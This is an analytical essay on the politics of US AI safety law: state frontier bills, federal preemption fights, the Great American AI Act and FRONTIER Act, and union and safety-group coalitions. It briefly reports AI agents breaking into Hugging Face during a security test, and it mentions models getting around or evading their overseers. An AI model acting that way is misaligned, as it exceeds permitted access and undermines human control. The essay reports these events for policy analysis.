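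OpenAI's record is harder to interpret than Anthropic's. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, didn't register a position on SB 53 and supported SB 315. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* cites a Politico report that OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in the year before SB 53 passed. By 2026, OpenAI was going to be subject to the California and New York laws whatever Illinois did, so SB 315 added little burden beyond the audits. Its support could therefore have been strategic accommodation, or the company could have come to accept this kind of law.

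### Did company support make the laws possible?

Supporters of the bargain can point out that Wiener lost in 2024, when most of the industry opposed him, and won in 2025 with a narrower bill and Anthropic's endorsement. An endorsement from a company that would have to comply also makes it harder for opponents to argue that compliance is impossible. Wiener had defended the earlier compromises by saying that "we can advance both innovation and safety" (quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024)).

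Critics can point to evidence that audits weren't impossible to pass. SB 53 passed the privacy committee unopposed while it still required them, and the governor's working group had stressed independent evaluation. Illinois later enacted audits with hardly any opposition in the legislature. But Illinois had an easier task than California, because it acted third and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is based there.

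The evidence doesn't show whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 with the audits. By the earlier arithmetic, if the bill kept most of its value without them, dropping them made sense unless Wiener was fairly confident that Newsom would sign the full version, and few sponsors would have been that confident after one veto.

Anthropic's part in the final cuts is also uncertain. It was listed as a supporter in September, whereas the committee attributed the changes to opponents. The trade associations' opposition seems to have lowered the requirements in 2025, and Anthropic's support seems to have helped pass what remained. In 2024 Anthropic had done some of both, asking for cuts and then partly endorsing the result.

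### Did anyone leave after getting what they wanted?

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, is the best test of defection. On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed the two digital replica laws it had sought. A week later the union's president and chief negotiator joined more than 125 entertainment figures, including the producer Shonda Rhimes and the director J.J. Abrams, in asking him to sign SB 1047. They thanked him for the replica laws and wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reports that the union also sent its own letter.

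In the earlier worked example, a group would change sides only if the broad rule cost it something, and SB 1047 cost actors almost nothing. Their continued support shows that winning protection doesn't automatically end a group's support, but it can't show what a group would do with money at stake.

A year later, SAG-AFTRA was not on the list of SB 53's supporters. The union may have quietly defected, but it wasn't on the June 2024 list for SB 1047 either. It joined that campaign late, when a famous name could still affect the governor's decision, and SB 53 faced a much milder fight. The other unions on the sponsors' 2024 list had won no protection comparable to SAG-AFTRA's that might have led them to leave, and most of them supported SB 53 too.

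### What was lost between SB 1047 and SB 315

States adopted concessions that other states had already made. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million in September 2025, and New York made the same cut for first violations a few months later. Hochul explained the change by citing the need for clearer duties, and the industry praised the match with California. Illinois copied New York's figures. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing.

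Copying can also raise requirements. Developers sell the same models nationwide, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, though Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork. A company that wants a single procedure will probably follow the strictest rule on each point, which would be New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois's annual audits. If so, Illinois has restored much of what California's audit clause would have done, and has done so sooner than California would have.

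Neither the liability clause nor SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm has come back. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a weak plan, follows it and reports its incidents on time has complied with the law.

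## Who held the coalition against federal preemption together?

The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would have little effect if Congress overrode them. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to override state AI laws several times since May 2025, each time offering to exempt a different set of laws. Those exemptions are a fair guide to whose opposition they most wanted to avoid.

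### The ten-year ban

On 22 May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included the ten-year ban on state AI laws, by 215 votes to 214. The ban had two exceptions. In its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, the AFL-CIO told House members that one was too narrow to save any real safeguard. The other spared state rules that carried criminal penalties, so a state could prosecute employers for firing workers by algorithm but could not simply let the workers sue.

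In the Senate, Ted Cruz's commerce committee tied the ban to federal broadband money, which helped it meet the rules for budget bills. On 18 June the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other union bodies asked senators to remove the ban. The signers included unions of screen actors, nurses and teachers, but also of electricians, iron workers, boilermakers and elevator constructors, whose members can find work on data centres. Within a year the nurses and the electricians were lobbying on opposite sides of a construction moratorium.

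The unions could agree to oppose the ban because the electricians gave up nothing by doing so. State AI laws rarely stop construction, so even a small or distant loss from AI was reason enough for the electricians to sign the letter. Other unions had something specific to protect, and the letter listed their complaints: secret algorithms that set nurses' patient assignments, generative AI that copies performers' likenesses, and software that monitors warehouse workers even in the bathroom. The pipefitters' union and the building trades' umbrella body did not sign. They may have disagreed, or nobody may have asked them in time.

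### Exemptions for children and musicians

On 29 June, Senators Blackburn and Cruz proposed a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and spared state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, deceptive business practices and people's rights over their name, image and voice.

These exemptions were aimed at groups that could sway Republican votes. Parents' organisations wanted the clauses on children. The clause on names and voices mattered to musicians and record labels in Nashville, in Blackburn's home state of Tennessee, where the ELVIS Act protects singers against AI imitations. A record label that cared only about imitations would have kept the state law it needed and had little reason to keep defending other state laws.

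But the exempted laws would survive only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Calemine (2025), who runs the AFL-CIO's government affairs office, wrote to senators on 30 June that this condition made the compromise "dangerously worse" than the ten-year ban, because it also applied to the common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence and fraud. If a chatbot gave someone bad medical advice and she sued its developer for negligence, the developer could argue that her claim put an undue burden on AI, and she would have to win that argument before a court considered her injury.

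Calemine wanted to kill the amendment, so he had reason to read it at its harshest, and courts might have read it more narrowly. But his worry was reasonable, because a vague exemption favours the side that can afford more litigation, and AI companies can afford more than their injured customers can.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise the same day, saying it could still let big technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. She then backed removing the ban altogether, as Calemine had asked senators to do. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a cosponsor of the NO FAKES Act, voted to keep it.

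That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the ban was sure to fall, few senators wanted to go on record defending it, and even Cruz voted to strike it. The contest was much closer a day earlier. Republicans held 53 seats, and the budget bill itself passed only because the vice president broke a tie. If Blackburn had stood by the compromise, its supporters might have found a majority. So the most important groups were probably those she listened to, advocates for children and Tennessee's musicians. The AFL-CIO had less influence over a conservative Republican, though its letter gave Democrats a reason not to accept a five-year ban.

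The safety coalition gave up nothing by refusing this bargain, because neither version put any safety duty on AI developers. The refusal also protected a good deal, since a five-year ban would have lasted until the middle of 2030 and all three states enacted their frontier safety laws within about a year of the vote. California or New York might have legislated anyway and given up the broadband money, but a governor who already had doubts about a safety bill would have had one more reason to veto it.

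### The defence bill, the order and the framework

On 19 November, Republicans were again circulating language to override state AI laws, this time for the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next day, the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on behalf of its 64 unions, calling the attempt "outrageous" so soon after the 99–1 vote. Republican leaders left the language out of the final bill. This proposal, too, would have weakened the states without giving the safety coalition a federal law in exchange.

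President Trump's executive order of 11 December called for a statute that would spare state laws on child safety, as the June compromise between Blackburn and Cruz would have done. The compromise would also have spared laws protecting people's likenesses, but Trump's order instead listed laws on data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. This change suited governors and local officials, who were facing angry meetings about data centres, but it did not help actors and musicians.

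Creators regained their place in the White House framework of 20 March 2026, a set of recommendations to Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that the framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Film studios welcomed the section on creators and did not comment on the rest.

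Blackburn now supported preemption. Her own draft of that month was meant to write Trump's order into law and create "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It centered on what her office called the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities. The first three are the groups she had said the 2025 compromise failed to protect. Her position was more consistent than it looked, because she would accept preemption if those groups got federal protection, and she had helped to end the 2025 ban when they didn't.

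Labour groups had their own view of what a federal law should contain. In the spring of 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, sent Congress a letter with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others (*More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories were concerned mainly with how employers use AI, and warned of discrimination and threats to workers' rights. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress, so at least one safety group was willing to support labour's demands even though they were outside its main focus.

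### What the Great American AI Act offered

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the earlier proposals, it would have given the safety coalition something substantial in exchange for preemption.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. This included risks from models a company used only internally, such as the risk that a model would get around its overseers. Companies could have owed up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

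According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to hire "independent verification organizations", licensed by a federal centre, to check twice a year whether they were obeying the law and whether their safety plans were good enough. The second check goes further than an audit of only whether a company has followed its own plan. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, including the independent contractors whom California had dropped from SB 53.

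In return, states would temporarily lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people used or deployed AI, and enforce generally applicable laws. Both the limit on the states and the audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress extended them.

The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how much "development" covered. Under the draft it meant anything a developer did, or directed others to do, before deployment. A state could forbid companies from offering children chatbots that have sexual conversations, because that is a rule on deployment. But if the state tried to protect children by requiring developers to remove sexual material from the training data, a developer could argue that this was a rule on development.

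One law the draft would have overridden was California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office confirmed the override in a document quoted by Roll Call. Creative workers had a particular reason to object, because writers and musicians who want payment for copying first need to know what developers copied, and the summaries help them find out.

The sponsors were less clear about the frontier safety laws. Trahan's office wrote that the bill would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but did not explain how that differed from preempting them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws, but DLA Piper thought it could.

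### Why labour's share of the bargain was small

The draft had a title on the workforce, which looked like an attempt to win over unions. The table of contents of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) lists training for teachers, scholarships, college centres, forecasts for jobs exposed to AI, a competition for better forecasts and a report on policy options. It lists only a study of whether to create a programme to help displaced workers.

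Federal law already requires large employers to give notice before mass layoffs. The main new duty on employers would have been to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in those layoffs. This would have helped unions measure job losses. But unions had been asking state legislatures for, among other things, a right to bargain over AI and limits on software that disciplines workers, and the new duty would have provided neither.

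This was a poor exchange for unions, which would have got information and training but few new rights. The state rules on employers that unions cared most about would probably have survived as rules on the use of AI, but unions couldn't be certain of that. They had also spent a year telling their members that preemption was dangerous.

On the day the draft appeared, Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions, jointly rejected it with a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called it a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies" and said that it blocked responsible state laws. They did not discuss the audits, and their claim that the bill gave "free rein" to billionaires is hard to reconcile with its fine of $1 million a day. The teachers' union's training academy depends on three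 AI companies, but the statement is evidence against the idea that company money had bought the union's silence.

The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the draft. On 18 June more than 130 organisations asked congressional leaders to reject it. They included the service employees' union SEIU, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the letter and set out its argument in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The signers said that states had deliberately written compatible laws, and that the bill would freeze the states' work "over the fear of a patchwork that has not materialized".

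They were mostly right about the frontier safety laws, since New York and Illinois had copied many of California's terms. They were less convincing about the damage. Demand Progress called the draft a federal ban on state regulation of AI, citing examples such as chatbots that flirt with children, sexual deepfakes and automated decisions about jobs. States regulate most of those as uses of AI, and the draft would not have preempted such laws.

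Other groups with split interests had less reason to take part. Preemption offered insurers little relief, because they would still have faced state rules on their claims software. Defence contractors were again outside the debate, because the definition of catastrophic risk excluded the federal government's lawful activities. Studios had already said they wanted courts to decide the copying dispute. Unions were the only large group with split interests whose opposition the sponsors had to deal with, and the federation's position meant its members did not have to choose between data centre jobs and workplace rules.

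### Inside the Democratic Party

House Democrats had set up a commission on AI led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer. Its leaders rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft within hours, saying that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". They did so even though the draft included two of Lieu's earlier bills and one of Foushee's, according to DLA Piper.

The commission also said that many of the organisations it had consulted, including labour and civil society groups, shared its view. This shows that the commission found the unions' opposition worth citing, though it doesn't prove that they changed its mind. In Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Lieu explains that a bill's sponsors have to win over outside groups as well as members of Congress. He adds that the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders.

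Republicans weren't united behind the draft either. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, favoured preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill, rather than to Obernolte. So the unions' refusal can't be the only reason the draft didn't advance.

### The case for taking the deal

Obernolte and Trahan argued that national risks required national protection. In an article that DLA Piper quotes, they wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty. They also argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Trahan's office added that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

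Their Republican allies cared more about uniformity. Erin Houchin of Indiana warned against falling behind China because of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws", in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, more modestly called the draft "an encouraging first step".

The argument about zip codes is weaker for frontier models than for most products, because when a developer tests a model to satisfy California, people in Wyoming use the tested model too. Federal law still has other advantages. Washington can license auditors and share classified weapons information with the people who check whether a model could help build weapons. A federal statute would also be safe from the Justice Department's campaign against state AI laws, which might yet persuade a court to strike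 one of them down.

Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake". He thought it would turn existing state rules from a floor into a ceiling just as the technology was moving fastest. ARI had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify preempting state laws.

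### The July rewrite

Seven weeks later, the sponsors returned with the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. They had narrowed preemption to transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

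| Proposal | Length of preemption | State laws overridden | State laws spared | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Ten years | Almost all rules specific to AI | Those with criminal penalties, and a few others | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five years | Similar | Child safety, likeness, deceptive practices and general law, unless too burdensome | None |
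| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three years | Rules on developing models | Rules on use and deployment, and general law | Safety plans, audits twice a year, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier risks | Rules on use, general law, protection of minors, state procurement | Safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports, closer checks on the biggest developers, emergency orders |

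The July bill was also stronger on safety in one important respect. It let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop training, releasing or even internally using a model that he found posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. None of the three state laws has a comparable power. The nearest equivalent was the release ban in California's failed SB 1047.

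Some safety advocates praised the bill. In *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found it meaningfully better than the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but supported the bill. According to *ICYMI*, also from Trahan's office, the group objected in June that the preemption clause reached too far but offered to help fix it, and the sponsors narrowed the clause in response.

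This account needs some caution, because a sponsor likes to present a former critic as proof that she listened. But it fits the texts, since the July clause is much narrower than the June one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The break-in probably did more than any letter to persuade the sponsors to add the new emergency powers.

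No union, studio or insurer appears among the supporters whom Trahan's office quoted. The unions' absence is consistent with their interests. The sponsors had dropped the workforce title, so the bill no longer offered unions anything specific, and it no longer threatened the state laws on likenesses, chatbots and workplace software that they had been fighting to protect. The breadth of the earlier proposals had held the coalition together. When the sponsors narrowed preemption to frontier safety, the groups most concerned with frontier safety began to bargain.

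Several safety groups moved towards a deal while the unions kept their position. Critics of split-interest groups usually fear the reverse, but the studios and the unions did not win a clause for themselves and leave the safety groups behind. The safety groups had not defected, since no law had passed and they had secured nothing yet.

ARI was less enthusiastic. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that preemption would start immediately, while the market for independent auditors would take years to develop. He also objected that preemption no longer had an end date. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which liked the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready.

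The July bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls them the best-designed part of that draft, because they covered the whole industry and nobody could sign them away. Under the July bill, any member of the public could report an incident to the government in confidence, but an employee who did so could still be fired.

The clause was also ambiguous about existing laws. It barred states from imposing "new" duties, which might suggest that the old ones were safe, but Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause was aimed at.

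### What the June refusal gave up

The June 2026 refusal is harder to judge than the 2025 one because this time it meant turning down a draft that would have put licensed auditors in every large frontier developer and protected whistleblowers there.

Even if Congress had passed the draft by the end of 2026, federal audits could not have begun until the government wrote rules and licensed auditors. Illinois's audits start in January 2028, so accepting the draft might have brought audits forward by a year at best. The federal duties would have expired around the end of 2029, and if courts had read preemption broadly, Illinois's law would have been suspended for much of the time before then.

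The draft was also unlikely to pass, because Scalise was unenthusiastic and it needed 60 votes in the Senate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety groups value the existing state laws at 60 and the June draft at 80. If their support would have given the draft a one in five chance of becoming law, supporting it was worth 64 to them, only 4 more than keeping the state laws. If refusing led to the July bill, worth 100, with a one in ten chance of becoming law, refusing was also worth 64. Groups can therefore lose nothing by refusing an offer that is better than the status quo, provided that the sponsors come back with a better one.

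Public Knowledge opposed the draft and told the sponsors what would change its mind, while Weingarten and Nelson asked Congress to reject it and start again. The sponsors came back, and Trahan credits the first approach. The flat refusal may still have helped her persuade Obernolte, because a Republican who wanted Democratic votes could see that the June text wouldn't win them.

The result was mixed for unions. Their state laws were safer after July, but they had lost the disclosure rule on layoffs and the study of help for displaced workers, and no federal bill offering them more was close to passing. They had given up very little on frontier safety because the sponsors had kept most of those duties.

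### A floor in place of a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act did not reach a vote before the election. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee session to amend and approve it. After the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By late September, the only measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

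Then Democrats won both chambers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that made the federal rules a minimum standard, overriding only weaker state laws and applying where a state had none. That would meet the unions' and Carson's main objection. Broadband Breakfast expects the revised bill to be the leading one when the new House meets in January.

A federal floor would also remove most of what Republicans stood to gain. Houchin supported the June draft because it promised one national standard, and under a floor a developer would have to obey both federal and Illinois law. Trump can veto any bill he thinks is too strict. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto should push Democrats towards lighter rules. Trahan may have to give up part of the floor, perhaps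 by letting federal law override state laws on a few points where uniformity matters most to companies.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In June, Lieu promised that his commission would have a framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, by the end of 2026. The commission's leaders had rejected Trahan's three-year preemption and thought the whole draft too small for the problem. Her floor removes only the first objection, so their framework could compete with the FRONTIER Act or add to it. If the framework revived the workforce title with stronger rights, unions would have a reason to lobby for a federal bill for the first time since the fight began.

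A floor would also leave judges to compare state and federal rules when neither is plainly more protective. Suppose a state requires an audit twice a year from any auditor the developer chooses, while federal law requires one audit a year from a licensed auditor. Unless Congress names someone to decide which is stronger, a developer that dislikes the state's rule could ask a court to find that the federal rule is stronger and preempts it.

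## Do mixed coalitions win more, and what do they give up?

The coalition that defeated the ten-year ban on state AI laws included electricians, nurses, actors and children's advocates. Its members only had to agree to oppose one proposal. Writing and passing a safety law takes much more agreement, so AI safety groups have to decide how many partners unlike themselves they want. Political scientists find that mixed coalitions often do better than coalitions of similar groups, depending on the issue and on how success is measured.

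### What the studies found

Early research found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than groups working alone, and sometimes did worse. Groups may look for allies mainly when they expect a hard fight, which would make coalitions seem less useful than they are. Later researchers compared coalitions with one another instead.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied coalitions that lobbied on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions, which unite different parts of society such as business associations and campaign groups, did better on issues that attracted a lot of attention, while coalitions of similar groups did better on quieter ones. Junk explains that an unlikely alliance shows politicians that groups with different interests agree. But partners in such an alliance also find it harder to work together, and they risk their reputations. When few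 people are watching, politicians have less use for this sign of agreement, but the alliance is just as difficult and risky for its members.

AI as a whole is now a prominent issue. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But hardly any voters follow arguments about what an auditor should check. If Junk's pattern holds in the United States, safety groups need allies unlike themselves to get a bill onto the agenda, and a smaller group of specialists to settle its wording.

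In his dissertation, *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017), Geoffrey Lorenz asked why US congressional committees take up some problems and ignore others. In a later article, he analysed the positions that organisations took on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that can pass, and Lorenz argues that they judge a bill's chances partly by who supports it. Committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes. Bills backed by large coalitions of similar groups had no such advantage, and neither did bills whose supporters gave heavily to campaigns.

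The link between varied support and committee action was stronger under divided government. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains that divided government changes the kind of support a bill needs. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress while Trump is president, so varied support may help an AI bill more than it did in 2026. The study can't prove that variety causes committees to act, though, because lobbyists may also join bills that already look likely to advance.

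Federal agencies also seem to favour varied coalitions. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments co-signed by several organisations on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that mixed different kinds of organisation. They did not favour bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

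In a second study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), Dwidar looked at groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. A coalition's finances and mix of organisations mattered to whether these groups gained influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged members, but working in a coalition did not by itself bring that influence. Her later book covers 1,700 coalitions, and in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* she writes that successful ones also had structures that helped members learn from each other and adapt.

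Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines the fight over the 1996 federal welfare reform in more depth. Phinney argues that groups representing poor people made up for their lack of money by lobbying with very different partners. The partners pooled different kinds of resources, and their joint support also gave legislators information about a proposal.

### What counts as winning

A researcher studying thousands of bills needs a measure of success that is easy to record. Lorenz used committee consideration, but a committee that considers a bill can also remove its main provisions. California's SB 53 became law, but it lost its requirement for independent audits between two Assembly committee hearings. Dwidar tracked particular recommendations, which reflects the content of a rule more directly, but an agency can accept a minor recommendation and ignore an important one.

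Studies like Junk's count a coalition as successful if policy ends up where the coalition wanted it. Success therefore depends on what the coalition asked for, and unlike partners may be able to agree only on something mild. Suppose safety groups lobbying alone ask for a law worth 100 to them and win 20% of the time, while a broad alliance asks for a law worth 30 to them and wins 50% of the time. The alliance would count as two and a half times as successful, but the safety groups' expected gain is 15 from the alliance and 20 from lobbying alone. At these odds, joining is better for them only if the alliance's request is worth more than 40 to them.

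Phinney's case shows that coalitions can influence a law without winning their main demand. Most advocates for the poor fought to keep the federal guarantee of cash assistance to poor families, but the 1996 law ended it. Their coalitions may have softened other parts of the law.

These studies give safety groups good reason to think that allying with dissimilar groups will help their bills get attention, but much less reason to think the resulting laws will be strong.

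### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most ambitious attempt at a broad alliance on AI began in January 2026 at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, where Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited people to meet. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people attended, and that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump.

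The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 the institute had brought together more than 100 leading technologists to write principles for AI research, and the endorsers included Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. Emilia Javorsky, who works for the institute, told Nguyen that company interests tended to take over such meetings because of the companies' size and funding.

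The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five themes, though Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34.

| Theme | Number of principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
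| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts of AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI systems |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm |

The campaign's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signers by early December. The organisations include the teachers' union AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Among the individuals are the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

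The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed the declaration, but the federation did not. The institute added a statement that it supported "the spirit" of the principles and that work must be central to any debate about AI. It then listed eight demands of its own, close to the eight principles that the federation's convention adopted three months later. The declaration mentions work only in general terms and doesn't mention copyright or collective bargaining. These documents contain no evidence that the alliance changed the federation's priorities.

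### What the declaration has led to

The institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, according to Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). Its tax status prevents it from endorsing candidates. The campaign group Ekō has been collecting signatures, which it promises to deliver to policymakers and company executives (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

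In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking him for mandatory testing and government approval of AI models, Axios reported. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon among the signers, along with staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. Trump's order of 2 June asked only for voluntary testing. The letter may have helped, though people familiar with the administration, who had reason to play down its influence, told Axios for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that Humans First, the conservative group behind the letter, had no influence in the White House.

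Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. Doing both would be very hard, since China has little reason to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to isolate it.

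More than 50 organisations launched a permanent Pro-Human AI Coalition the same day (Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026)). The coalition plans to coordinate AI policy work, test campaign messages and design alternative AI systems. Its steering committee of five organisations includes the institute and Project Liberty, but no union.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence, which the declaration would prohibit until it is safe. Congress has not passed the bill. As of December, the alliance had gained publicity and supporters but had not won any legislation.

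### The case for a broad alliance

The Future of Life Institute has about 35 full-time staff, and the AFT has nearly 2 million members. Safety groups have expertise and some money, but few have members who can fill a legislator's town hall. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, told Nguyen that her union could have pressed for child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would feel more pressure from an alliance of unions, churches and some of their usual opponents.

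A broad alliance may also help win votes in Congress. A federal safety law would probably need support from some Republican senators as well as Trump's signature, and Bannon can reach Republican voters who would ignore a letter from computer scientists. Safety campaigners have struggled to elect Republican allies. Gage reports that the Democrats backed by the Anthropic-funded Public First network won in November 2026, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the losses are weak evidence about whether Republican voters dislike AI safety. But they leave safety groups with fewer Republican allies in office and a greater need to find others.

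Interest groups in general seem to be moving away from cross-party coalitions. Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, discussed research by the political scientist Jesse Crosson, who finds that groups increasingly take positions outside their own fields to unite their party's side. This may prevent the broader coalitions that bills need. It could also make an alliance across parties stand out more to legislators.

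Heaney and Leifeld add that members may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see its breadth as a sign that it will win. That would help a new alliance whose members have many other causes to support.

The claim to speak for the public has some support too. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Eight in ten preferred human control of AI, with strong oversight and limits, and one in ten preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The institute chose the wording, and few people would choose the second option as stated. Voters would probably have been more divided if asked to weigh oversight against, say, cheaper medicine or a lead over China.

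### What unlike partners may mean by the same words

In a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote about asking people what they meant by "consciousness" and getting very different answers. People who value different things can unite behind the word because they don't notice the differences, which Critch called a conflationary alliance. Its members, like those of any mixed coalition, have a reason to leave their shared terms vague, because they would lose allies if they defined them clearly.

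"Human control" could work the same way. A nurse may want to override software that sets staffing levels, while a safety researcher wants to be sure a frontier model can't evade its operators. A law giving nurses that power would let politicians say they had put humans in charge, but would do nothing about the frontier model. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, finds a similar confusion over sharing the wealth from AI. Trump and Sanders both like the idea of public ownership, but would do opposite things with it.

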